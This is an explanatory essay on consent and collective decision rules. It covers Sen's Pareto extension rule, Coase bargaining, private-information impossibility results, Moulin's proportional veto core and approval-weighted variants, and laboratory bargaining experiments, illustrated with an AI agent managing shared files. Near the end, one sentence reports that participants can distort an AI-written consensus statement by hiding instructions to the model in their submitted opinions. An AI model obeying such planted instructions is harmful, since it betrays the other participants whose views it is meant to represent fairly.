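Another problem with majority rule is that the group's preferences can form a cycle when there are three or more options. Suppose one voter ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, a second ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*, each by two votes to one.

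The economist Amartya Sen found a rule that avoids such circles and still treats all voters alike. Under the *Pareto extension rule*, the group prefers one option to another only if nobody thinks it worse and at least one person thinks it better. In every other case the two options tie. Formally, write *x* Rᵢ *y* if person *i* thinks *x* at least as good as *y*, and *x* Pᵢ *y* if she prefers it. The group prefers *x* to *y* if and only if

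*x* Rᵢ *y* for every person *i*, and *x* Pᵢ *y* for at least one person *i*.

If the group prefers neither *x* nor *y*, the options tie. Everyone has a veto, since the group can never prefer *y* to *x* while anyone prefers *x*.

Sen proved in 1969 that, with at least three options, this is the only rule that meets the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
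- It compares two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- It gives a verdict on every pair, even if the verdict is a tie, and its strict preferences never conflict. If the group prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it must prefer *x* to *z*.

The last condition doesn't require ties to be consistent. Suppose Ann ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z* and Bob ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, so the group does too, yet *z* ties with each of them. Kenneth Arrow had shown that if ties must be consistent as well, conditions much like these can be met only by making one person a dictator. Allan Gibbard later showed that, even without equal treatment of voters, rules of this kind create a set of people who get their way when they agree and can each block the others when they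 disagree. If the rule treats all voters alike, that set must include everyone, which is why each voter has a veto.

Sen's theorem seems to favour consent, but a tie doesn't determine what the group should do. If the office worker's colleagues disagree about who may open which folders, two sets of permissions tie whenever some colleagues prefer one and some prefer the other. The file store still has to use one of them. Keeping the present settings favours the status quo, which the rule itself doesn't do, while drawing lots may impose new settings on people who refused them.

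### Rae's objection to a universal right of consent

The same difficulty led Rae (1975) to argue, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, that a universal right of consent is impossible, because keeping things as they are also imposes on people. In Brian Barry's example, five strangers share a railway compartment, and one wants to smoke while another objects. Either the passengers may smoke or they may not. If nobody has to live under an arrangement they refuse, the smoker can veto a ban and the objector can veto permission, which leaves no possible arrangement.

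Rae applies this to the law. The law either requires an act, forbids it or permits it, so a legislature that does nothing still leaves some policy in force. The contradiction arises whenever every possible policy has at least one opponent. This is almost always the case in a large population, for the same reason that the office worker could expect at least one of her 1,000 colleagues to refuse.

Unanimity rules escape the contradiction by letting one option, usually the existing policy, stand without anybody's consent. Under Wicksell's rule, as Rae reads it, that option is to spend nothing, so even an old programme ends unless almost everyone agrees to continue it. Rae makes a similar point about the American politician John C. Calhoun, who wanted states such as South Carolina to be able to block existing tariffs as well as new ones. Whichever option stands by default, the people it harms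 have to persuade everybody else. Rae objects that a veto on redistribution would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child went unfed. His criticism also covers Wolff's unanimous direct democracy.

Buchanan and Tullock believed that payments could often bring everyone to agree. If a factory's smoke does more damage than it would cost to prevent, its neighbours could pay the owners to install cleaner equipment. But the neighbours never consented to the smoke, and they have to pay only because it is the status quo. Poor neighbours may be unable to raise the money.

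A defender of consent can reply that acting on people differs from leaving them alone, and that the right of consent covers what others do to a person, not every state of affairs she lives in. People can always obey this rule as long as they can refrain from acting on others, so the contradiction disappears. Rae's argument therefore rules out a universal veto over outcomes, but not a veto over actions.

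The reply works best for someone who can leave things alone, such as the office worker's AI agent, which can decline to reorganise the files. It works less well for governments, because preserving the status quo takes action too. If a desperate parent tries to take one of the fur coats to sell for food, police officers will use force to stop her, although she may never have agreed to the laws that make the coat someone else's. If a defender answers that the police don't wrong her because the owner has a right to the coat, then that right justifies the force, whether or not she consented.

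The company that runs the file store is in a similar position if its current settings expose the personnel records. Shutting the server down would stop the exposure but also cut off colleagues who rely on it, and the company may have promised them access. The agent can avoid acting without consent by turning down the job, but the company can't avoid it just by leaving the settings unchanged.

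## Models of paying objectors for their agreement

Buchanan and Tullock thought that a factory and its neighbours could often reach agreement by paying each other. If they were right, a consent constraint need not lead to paralysis. Everyone would keep a veto, and those who gain from a project would offer the objectors enough to change their minds. Each person would decide for herself whether the offer was good enough, whereas in the compensation schemes Nozick discussed, someone else decides what a person's loss is worth.

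### Coase's bargain

The best-known argument for this approach comes from the economist Ronald Coase. His example in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, at a price of $1 a ton, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he will keep a third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, so the cattle-raiser will again keep it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The herd is therefore the same size under either law, though the law determines who pays whom.

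According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, any project whose gains exceed its losses can win the agreement of everyone it affects, because the winners can pay the losers and still gain.

Coase thought that bargaining usually has costs, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others keep to it. Smoke from a factory may affect a vast number of people. In such cases, he thought that government regulation might work better than bargaining, or that it might be best to do nothing, neither of which requires each person's consent.

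Easier communication would remove some of these costs. The office worker's AI agent could send all 1,000 colleagues an offer within seconds. But the cattle-raiser and the farmer also have the advantage of both knowing what the crops are worth.

### When each person's price is private

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a group that can carry out a project only if everyone agrees. Each person alone knows how much she would gain or lose, and her value is independent of everyone else's. They prove, under very mild conditions, that the probability of a worthwhile project going ahead approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

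Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, had reached a similar result for a polluting plant that must settle with its neighbours. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that the settlement fails because each resident has a right to clean air. The firm therefore has to compensate all of them, and they exaggerate the harm to get more. With enough residents, the firm can't meet their claims and still make a profit.

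Suppose a plant would earn 0.9 for each resident of a town, in some unit of money. The harm to each resident is either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and only she knows which. In a town of 100 people the plant would earn 90 and do about 50 of harm, so it is clearly worth running. The bargaining breaks down in four steps:

1. A resident whom the plant would harm refuses to agree for less than 1.
2. The plant can't tell who these residents are, so it has to rely on what people claim.
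3. A resident who wouldn't be harmed can also claim 1. Her only risk is that her claim makes the total too high and stops the plant from opening, in which case she gets nothing. If the others are honest and the plant opens whenever there are at most 90 claims, this happens only if exactly 90 of the other 99 residents are harmed, which is practically impossible.
4. Everyone therefore claims 1. The claims come to 100, and the plant has only 90.

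The plant could try paying people to admit that it wouldn't harm them. Let *Q*₁ be the chance that it runs if a particular resident claims harm, and *Q*₀ the chance if she says there is none. A harmed resident needs an expected payment of at least *Q*₁ to agree. An unharmed resident could get the same amount by lying, so she also needs at least *Q*₁ to tell the truth. The plant earns 0.9 per resident when it runs, so to break even on average it needs

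0.9 × (*Q*₀ + *Q*₁)/2 ≥ *Q*₁, which means *Q*₀/*Q*₁ ≥ 11/9.

One resident's honest report must therefore make the plant at least 22 per cent more likely to run. In a large town, a single report has that much influence only under a scheme that keeps the plant shut unless unusually few people claim harm. The table shows the highest chance of running that any scheme can achieve.

| Residents | Chance that the plant's earnings cover the harm | Highest chance that it can run with everyone's agreement |
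|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.002 |

The office worker would face the same problem if she tried to buy her colleagues' agreement. Suppose her plan is worth $20 to each of the 990 colleagues who like it and costs each of the ten objectors $200. The gains come to $19,800 and the losses to $2,000. But if her agent offers $200 to anyone who objects, and 90 supporters pretend to object, the payments come to $20,000, which is more than the plan is worth to its supporters.

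Giving the plant a right to pollute doesn't solve the problem. The residents would then have to pay it to stop. As Neeman explains, each would understate how much she minds the smoke so that the others pay more, and the plant would go on polluting even when clean air was worth more than its profits. Coase's herd was the same size whatever the law was, but in a large town with private values, whatever the law allows at the start tends to continue.

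These results assume that people lie whenever they gain from it. If 50 of the 100 residents are harmed, the plant can pay every claim as long as at least ten of the other 50 tell the truth. If the plant earned only 0.6 per resident, 40 of those 50 would have to be honest. Whether bargaining works therefore depends on how much the project gains and how honest people are, and only experiments can measure honesty.

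### Using what residents know about each other

In the plant example, a resident cannot infer from her own harm whether her neighbours are harmed. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, argues that this assumption is often unrealistic. Scientific findings about a pollutant, for example, may change many people's opinions of it at once. He shows that if people's harms are correlated, a large group may be able to approve a project whenever it is worthwhile.

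Suppose nobody knows how many of the 100 residents the plant would harm, and every number from none to all is equally likely. A harmed resident will suspect that many others are harmed too, and will put the chance that all of them are at about one in 50. An unharmed resident will put the chance that all the others are harmed at about one in 5,000. The plant can promise to pay each resident about 41 times the harm, but only if all 100 claim to be harmed. To a harmed resident, this promise is worth about 0.81 times the harm, which matches the harm she expects given the chance that the plant stays shut. An unharmed resident would gain less than 0.01 times the harm by lying.

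This scheme gets residents to report honestly at almost no cost, but it is a strange way to obtain consent. If all 100 residents claim harm, the plant doesn't open, because the harm would exceed its earnings. So when the plant does open, the residents it harms get no compensation. They agreed to this in advance, but only as a gambler agrees to lose a bet, and people who dislike risk might well refuse. Someone would also have to cover the plant's bill of about 4,100 when it had earned nothing. Pesendorfer acknowledges that such large payments are a drawback. He finds that the plant can still sometimes run in a large town if it has to cover every payment from its earnings at the time.

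The scheme also relies on inferring people's harm from their beliefs. Neeman (2004), *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, points out that two people may have the same beliefs about everyone else but different preferences. For instance, an asthmatic and her healthy neighbour may have read the same report on the plant and expect the same number of people to suffer. Neeman proves that when people can differ in this way, the probability that a group voluntarily pays for a shared benefit still falls to zero as the group grows, even if its members' values are highly correlated. This is a strong reply for very large groups but less informative about a town of 100, because the upper limit he proves on that probability shrinks only with the twelfth root of the group's size. Making the group 1,000 times larger lowers the limit by less than half.

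### Agreeing before anyone knows

The plant could also ask for agreement before the residents know how the smoke will affect them. Each then expects a harm of 0.5, so an offer of 0.6 appeals to everyone and leaves the plant a profit of 0.3 per resident. Later, about half of them find that they have accepted 0.6 for a harm of 1.

Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018), in *Pollution claim settlements reconsidered*, study this kind of contract between a firm and a single town, such as a permit for fracking whose effects are still uncertain. If payments can go in either direction, the contract leads to the best level of production. But if the town can't pay the firm, the firm may write a contract that allows too much pollution when the harm turns out to be high.

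Hellwig (2021) shows in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that a group sharing the cost of a public project can make efficient decisions and exactly cover its costs if members accept the payment scheme before learning how much they value the project. If they could still refuse afterwards, some would, and the payments would no longer cover the cost. The scheme's designer must also know what members believe about each other. A scheme that works without this knowledge can't always balance its budget exactly, though the imbalance is likely to be small in a large group.

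People who sign early still consent to a risk, much as a patient may agree to an operation knowing that it could go badly, but they give up the right to withdraw. That right matters a great deal in the plant case, because the people who would use it are the ones who have learned that the smoke harms them. An early agreement also has to be signed before anyone knows how they will be affected, and a resident with asthma already has a good idea.

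### Dropping the veto

Economists often recommend taking away the veto. Miceli (2009), in *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use*, argues that the state should use taxation when people avoid paying for a public good, and eminent domain, the power to force a sale, when landowners hold out against a large project. Both make large projects possible, but they replace consent with compulsion, even if the state pays landowners a fair price.

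Majority rule does the same to the losing side. If 51 of the 100 residents are unharmed, the plant can win a vote by offering everyone 0.01, and the other 49 get almost no compensation for their harm. Dearden (1997) reports in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* that Mailath and Postlewaite showed that a very large group can use majority rule to fund a project only by taking an extreme amount from the minority.

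Neeman (1999) looks for a milder solution, in which the law divides the right between the two sides. For example, the firm may run its plant at up to half capacity, and the residents may refuse anything above that. A resident who exaggerates her harm might then have to pay towards reducing pollution, while one who understates it might get too little compensation for accepting more pollution. With the right division, the temptations to exaggerate and to understate cancel out, and residents tell the truth. In one example with 15 residents, this works if the firm may use between 53.1 and 53.8 per cent of capacity without asking, but in a slightly different version no division works.

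For these harder cases, Neeman proposes compulsory arbitration. He measures coercion by how much worse off people end up than their legal rights guarantee. In a simplified model, he shows that the total coercion needed shrinks rapidly towards zero as the town grows, and that only the firm is coerced.

How close this comes to consent depends on which rights people start with. If the plant is almost certain to be worth running, Neeman's formula gives the firm the right to run it at nearly full capacity from the beginning. The arbitrator then doesn't have to override the residents' rights, because the residents have hardly any. Someone who thought they had a right to clean air would say that the law took it away without their consent.

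### Leaving people out

Dearden keeps the requirement that everyone agree to pay, but lets the group exclude people from the benefits. Suppose a professional society wants to invite a speaker who charges $1,000, and 50 of its 100 members would each pay up to $30 to hear her. If anyone may attend, each member can claim to have no interest and listen for free. If the society sells tickets for $20, those 50 members have to pay to get in, and their money covers the fee. A member who would pay only $5 stays outside, although admitting that member would cost the society nothing.

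For projects with a fixed cost of this kind, Dearden proves that an auction-like scheme becomes almost fully efficient as the group grows. Nobody pays without choosing to, so the scheme also respects consent. It suits toll roads, public parks and cable television, where the operator can keep out people who don't pay.

Excluding people from a harm is harder. The plant can't keep its smoke away from the residents who refuse, but it can pay people to move. In 2002, American Electric Power tried this in Cheshire, an Ohio village of 221 people beside one of its coal-fired plants. *Selling Mayberry* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2004) notes that the plant was worth much more than the village, yet the buyout avoided the holdout problems that economists would expect. The paper attributes this partly to the residents' community ties.

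The case is encouraging for voluntary bargaining, but the company didn't need everyone to agree. American Electric Power (2002) announced that it was buying most of the land but that some owners had chosen not to sell. The Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* counted about a dozen holdouts and reported that sellers had to agree not to bring health claims. The Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind* describes one holdout, an 82-year-old woman who had lived there for 64 years, repainting her front door. In the economists' models, everyone has a price at which they would agree. She could turn down the company's money and keep her house, but she couldn't stop the plant by refusing.

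## Voting rules that give minorities a limited veto

A group choosing among several options can let a minority veto a share of them proportional to its size, which is a compromise between unanimity and majority rule. A tenth of the members could then exclude roughly the tenth of the options they like least, but couldn't stop the group from acting.

### Striking options off a list

Dennis Mueller proposed a simple veto procedure in 1978, which Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) describe in *Computing the proportional veto core*. Each member adds one option to a list that already includes the status quo. Members then take turns striking off the remaining option they like least. Ten members would start with eleven options and leave one, which is nobody's least favorite. However, the result can depend on who goes first.

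The economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups, without giving anyone a turn. Under the rule in *The proportional veto principle* (1981), which he developed further in 1982, *t* people out of *n* may rule out

⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1

of *m* options, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, 35 people out of 100 may rule out three options out of ten. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group is large enough to rule out everything outside that set. The *proportional veto core* consists of the options that no group can block.

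Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule would choose *a*. Under Moulin's rule the 40 may exclude one option, so they exclude *a*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so *c* is eliminated too, leaving *b*. If the options are presidents, *a* may still be the better choice, because 60 per cent of the public would keep opposing *b*, but *b* looks better if they are meeting times or peace settlements.

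Moulin proved that at least one option always survives every group's veto, and Mueller's procedure shows why. Suppose ten people have each struck off a different one of eleven options, and four of them want to block the one that remains. They would have to rule out everything outside some set of options that all four prefer to it. But each of the four has already struck off an option they like less than the one that remains. Those four options and the remaining one all lie outside the set, so the group would have to rule out at least five options, and four people may rule out only four.

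*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) considers a stronger veto, which lets a group block an option even if its members prefer different alternatives to it. This veto can rule out every option. Suppose one person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The first rules out *c* and the second rules out *a*. Together they also rule out *b*, because each of them prefers another option to it.

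### Reasons to withhold collective consent

Moulin's rule uses rankings, which don't show whether anybody finds an option acceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) add this information by having each person rank the options and draw a line below the ones she accepts. Any number of options may pass, including none, and someone later chooses among those that do. The operator of an automated electricity grid, for example, might use such a procedure to decide what the system may do without asking a human.

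The paper gives three reasons for withholding collective consent from an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

An *approval threshold* deals with lack of support. An option passes if at least a chosen share of people, such as half, accept it.

The *disapproval veto core* protects minorities. Take a group of *s* people out of *n*, none of whom accepts a particular option, and let *b* be the share of all the options that every one of them prefers to it. The group blocks the option if

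*s*/*n* > 1 − *b*.

This is Moulin's rule, except that nobody may help block an option they accept. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, any rule must block at least as much as this one. The main condition is that a united minority can exclude its share of the options when everyone else has the opposite preferences.

But the disapproval veto core can pass an option that hardly anyone accepts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat consider plans A, B, C and D. Ann ranks A last, Ben B and Cat C, and all three rank D second to last. Each blocks the plan they rank last, so only D passes, even though all three reject it.

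Doubling everyone's veto, so that a group blocks an option when 2*s*/*n* > 1 − *b*, lets any majority exclude what it rejects, but it also doubles the power of every minority. Oddly, adding a person who rejects an option can prevent the group from blocking it. If she doesn't share the group's ranking, she increases *n* but not *s*.

Dong and colleagues therefore prefer the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the objectors with the people who accept the option. If *a* people accept it, the group blocks it when

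*s*/*a* > 1 − *b*.

An option that nobody accepts never passes. If more than half the people reject an option, *s* is larger than *a*, so they can block it no matter how they rank the other options. An additional objector can't make a failing option pass, because *a* stays the same.

The *disapproval Smith set* deals with clearly better options. To compare options *c* and *d*, it uses

*N*(*c*, *d*) = the number of people who accept *c* but not *d*, plus the number who accept neither and prefer *c* to *d*.

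Option *c* at least ties with *d* if *N*(*c*, *d*) ≥ *N*(*d*, *c*). As with majority rule, these comparisons can form a cycle, so an option passes if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option. If there are options that everyone accepts, those options pass and no others do. Applying this test to the options that survive the approval-weighted veto core covers all three reasons for withholding consent.

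### Twenty objectors and forty

Dong and colleagues, following Moulin, define a group's *veto power* as the largest share of the options that it can exclude no matter how everyone else votes. The table applies their formulas to groups of 20 and 40 people out of 100. The percentages are upper limits because the inequalities are strict.

| Rule | 20 objectors | 40 objectors |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 people must accept | none | none |
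| At least 90 people must accept | all options | all options |
| Disapproval veto core | 20% | 40% |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 25% | 67% |
| Disapproval veto core with doubled vetoes | 40% | 80% |
| Disapproval Smith set | none | none |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 25% | 67% |

A threshold rule gives a minority either a full veto or none. If 90 out of 100 people must accept an option, a group of eleven can exclude every option, but a group of ten can't exclude any. Under the approval-weighted rule, a group of *s* people in a population of *n* has veto power of *s*/(*n* − *s*). This is close to the group's share of the population when the group is small, and reaches 100 per cent when the group includes half the people.

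### Ten colleagues and a deletion date

Suppose ten people share a file store and want an AI agent to delete old versions of their documents. They consider keeping each version for a whole number of months, from one to ten. Seven want to save space, so they prefer shorter periods and accept anything up to five months. The other three are auditors who prefer longer periods and accept only six months or more.

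The auditors prefer nine of the ten periods to one month, so *b* is 0.9 and 1 − *b* is 0.1. 1 − *b* rises by 0.1 with each extra month, to 0.5 for five months. Under the disapproval veto core, the auditors' power is 3/10, which is enough to block one and two months but not three, because 0.3 isn't greater than 0.3. Under the approval-weighted rule their power is 3/7, or about 0.43, so they can also block three and four months. Under both rules the other seven can block everything from six months up.

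| Rule | Periods that pass |
|---|---|
| At least five people must accept | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 months |
| Disapproval veto core | 3, 4 and 5 months |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 5 months |
| Disapproval Smith set | 5 months |
| Disapproval veto core with doubled vetoes | none |
| Everyone must accept | none |

Of the periods the majority accepts, five months is closest to what the auditors want. The Smith set selects it because, when four and five months are compared, only people who reject both count, and all three auditors prefer five.

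This compromise requires a flexible majority. If the seven accepted only one month, the auditors would block it under the approval-weighted rule. With nothing passed, the agent would keep every old version, which might suit the auditors. Under the Smith set alone, one month would pass and the auditors would get nothing.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five collections of cases. The most relevant is CoVal, which OpenAI published in January 2026. Its participants ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The researchers used the 319 cases in which someone had flagged an answer.

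| Dataset | Cases | Half-approval rule passed an option that a minority could block | Disapproval veto core passed an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated votes | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Priorities for kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Dilemmas for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

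The middle column counts answers that the disapproval veto core would have excluded. With four answers, a minority could block one only if more than a quarter of the raters flagged it and preferred the other three. Majority approval passed such an answer in about one case in six.

The approval-weighted rule never failed either test, but that follows from the mathematics, so the data add no support for it. The data do show how often the simpler rules fail, though this depends on how the researchers built the cases. For kidney patients, they generated 100 hypothetical patients at random and used 301 people's survey answers to calculate which patients each person would accept. For self-driving cars, the "voters" were statistical models of 137 countries.

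The CoVal ratings came from real people, but flagging was optional, and the researchers counted every unflagged answer as accepted. Someone who skipped the question counts as accepting all four answers, which falls well short of meeting Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent. This may help explain why unanimity was so common. In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one answer had no flags. In 132 of those, the approval-weighted rule also passed an answer that somebody had flagged. Adding the Smith set prevented this.

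### Who writes the list

All the veto rules measure a group's power as a share of the list, so whoever writes the list can change the result. In the file store, if the seven colleagues leave out the periods from six to ten months, none of which would have passed anyway, three and four months now pass as well as five under the approval-weighted rule. If they instead add ten absurd options, such as deleting old versions after one hour, two hours and so on up to ten hours, nobody accepts these. But the auditors dislike them even more than one month, so the share of the list that the auditors prefer to one month shrinks, and all five periods from one to five months pass.

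The auditors can use the same tactic. If they add periods from eleven to twenty months, they prefer 15 of the 20 options to five months, so they can block that period and nothing passes. Applying the Smith set afterwards would undo the majority's manipulation and leave only five months, but it can't restore an option that the auditors have already blocked.

Ianovski and Kondratev prove that under any rule that always chooses from Moulin's core, adding a near-copy of one option changes the result in some cases. A threshold avoids this problem because it judges each option separately. But Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that do so while treating people alike, treating equally ranked options alike and never penalising an option for gaining acceptance. A group that wants to give minorities a proportional veto therefore has to make sure that the list of options is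 fair.

Mueller's solution was to let each member propose one option. That stops one person from flooding the list, but seven allies among ten people would still write seven of the eleven entries. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) instead weights each option by how many people rank it among their top *k*. Absurd options that nobody ranks that highly then have no effect, though a majority could still add options that its own members like. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes *k* as controlling the balance between majority power and minority protection. It also reports that researchers have applied Moulin's original core to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

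Sometimes a language model writes the options that people vote on. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, turns people's opinions into draft statements of their common ground. The participants rank the drafts, and a voting method that favours majorities picks the winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Moulin's core instead. Because a model could write endless statements, the paper measures a share of the statements by how often the model produces statements of that kind.

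Chooi and colleagues' approach turns the problem of near-copies into an advantage. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and insults a minority once. Under Moulin's rule, a minority of just over 1 per cent can block the insult. The Habermas machine's voting method treats the 99 interchangeable summaries as one option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. This is a good reply to the objection about lists, but only if the model produces a fair range of statements. Chooi and colleagues accept that people must find that range broadly acceptable.

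The method finds a winner by drawing a batch of statements, then repeatedly picking a person at random to strike off the one they like least until one remains. The number of statements doesn't depend on the size of the population, so the method could work for a whole country. But if a blocking group must prefer an extra 10 per cent of the possible statements, and the method must succeed 95 per cent of the time, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to pick the worst from all of them.

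Other recent proposals select several outcomes instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has a model write several statements, each representing part of the group, and *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's core to elected committees. These methods suit summarizing opinion or filling seats on a board, but the file store needs a single deletion date.

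The list may also leave out the most important option, which is not to use an AI system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should first decide collectively whether to use one. If every option on the list involves an AI agent deleting files, people who want no agent can only choose the one they dislike least.

### Who votes, and whether they are honest

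A proportional veto also depends on who counts as a voter. If seven more colleagues who barely use the file store join the vote and accept anything up to five months, the auditors' power under the approval-weighted rule halves from 3/7 to 3/14, even though nothing has changed for the auditors themselves. They can then block only the one-month and two-month options.

In the case of the office worker with 1,000 colleagues, ten objectors could exclude an option only if the list had at least 100 options, and a single objector could do so only if it had at least 1,000. With a list that long, deadlock could return, because each person could rule out a different option, as Ann, Ben and Cat did.

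Bachmann and colleagues want to include everyone an AI system affects and suggest giving some groups more weight at some stages of its development. They think these weights should be set democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. This is sensible, but the council would need its own rule for who may vote.

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and leave open what happens if they don't. Ianovski and Kondratev show that under Moulin's core, whether someone can gain by lying depends on how they judge the surviving options. Someone who cares only about the best surviving option can't gain by lying, but someone who cares about the worst sometimes can. People who fear what an agent might do with the permission it is given are likely to care about the worst.

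Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all like D least, and each likes a different plan second least. If they rank the plans honestly, they exclude D and the other three plans survive. Ann could instead rely on the others to exclude D, and veto the plan she likes second least by ranking it last. But if all three do this, they exclude A, B and C, and Moulin's rule selects D. The approval-weighted rule would at least reject D, since nobody marked it as acceptable.

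Participants can cheat in other ways when a procedure uses AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that they can distort a consensus statement by hiding instructions to the model in the opinions they submit.

### Whether the outvoted have consented

If the agent deletes old versions after five months, it does something all three auditors marked as unacceptable. They helped shape the decision and blocked the four periods they disliked most without having to persuade anyone, but they haven't consented to the result. Dong and colleagues say that readers may substitute "approval" for "consent" in their paper, but the individuals who lose haven't approved either.

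Political scientists call losing voters' willingness to accept the result "losers' consent", a phrase that also appears in the subtitle of *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). A limited veto might well increase that willingness, but people can accept a result without having given permission for it.

The auditors might have consented to the procedure, as Locke's founders did. Someone who expected to be in the minority on some questions would have good reason to prefer the approval-weighted rule to majority rule. But the auditors would need to have actually agreed to the procedure and known how the group would write its lists.

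A limited veto is most convincing where people must share one arrangement and no one has a right to a particular result, as with the deletion date. It is a poor substitute for consent where an action would seriously wrong one person, as when the agent would delete the only copy of a colleague's work. Dong and colleagues suggest using their rules when discussion has failed to produce agreement, for instance in an assembly on the use of personal data.

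## Laboratory experiments on groups that must agree

When each member of a group can block a decision, people might hold out for more money, or accept a poor offer because refusing would leave everyone with less. Economists can't tell from theory alone which they will do, so they pay volunteers to play the same game under different decision rules.

### Dividing a sum of money

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that reaching agreement costs more as the voting rule gets closer to unanimity. They put 48 Oxford students into groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Every student proposed a division and voted on the others' proposals, and a computer picked one proposal at random. If it had enough votes, the students got their shares. If not, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and they tried again. Half the students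 played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each played 15 games with changing partners and took home the winnings from one game.

In theory, the first proposal should always pass. If it fails, £18 is left and each player can expect a third of it, so a selfish player should accept £6 now. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so he can offer one player £6, keep £14 and give the third player nothing. Under unanimity, he has to offer £6 to both other players and keeps £8.

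In the experiment, 87 per cent of first proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Under majority rule, most proposers learned to leave someone out. In the last ten games, over three quarters of their proposals gave one player nothing, although they offered their ally more than the theory predicts. Under unanimity, almost everyone proposed a nearly equal split.

The students also rejected low offers more often under unanimity, refusing 64 per cent of offers of about £6, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule, where a player who refuses may get nothing next time. But refusing earned them very little. In the 22 cases where a player under unanimity voted against a proposal that the computer then picked, the average offer rose from 28 per cent of £20 to 32 per cent of £18, a gain of 16 pence, while the group as a whole lost £2. If later proposals passed as often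 as first ones, delay would cost a group about 4 per cent of its money under unanimity and 1.5 per cent under majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock were right that delay costs more under unanimity, but the groups were far from paralysed.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with 101 students, in groups of three sharing £20 or groups of seven sharing £50. This time the sum halved after each rejected proposal. The table shows how many first proposals passed.

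| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

As groups grew, unanimity went from 14 percentage points behind majority rule to 8, though this change may be due to chance. Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to fall further behind. People in larger groups did not bargain harder under unanimity either, although Miller and Vanberg had expected this. In groups of seven, players accepted 75 per cent of offers below an equal share.

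More proposals failed under unanimity mainly because more people had to say yes. In groups of seven, players voted for 91 per cent of the others' proposals. If six players each agreed independently with that probability, a proposal would pass 0.91⁶ ≈ 57 per cent of the time. In fact, 67 per cent passed, because refusals tended to fall on the same proposals.

The main limitation of both experiments is that no proposal could leave anyone worse off than they would be with no deal. The students disagreed only about how to share a gain, whereas a colleague who refuses to let an AI agent delete her files may not want the plan to go ahead at all.

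### When majorities settle too soon

*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) reports an experiment in which the sum to be divided could grow, so delay could benefit the group. Suppose three people can divide £20 now or an expected £24 in the next round, when each could expect £8. Under majority rule, a proposer can give one ally £8 and keep £12, so he prefers not to wait, and the group loses the extra £4. Under unanimity, he would have to give the other two £8 each and would keep only £4, so he prefers to wait.

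The experiment supported this prediction, and unanimity was more efficient where the theory predicted it would be. Groups using majority rule shared more equally than the theory predicted, and their members were less likely to be left out later.

### Mock juries

Members of a group may also want the same thing but be unsure how to get it. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) studied mock juries of three or six people. Each juror had some private evidence about whether the defendant was guilty, and the jury needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to convict. Some juries could deliberate first.

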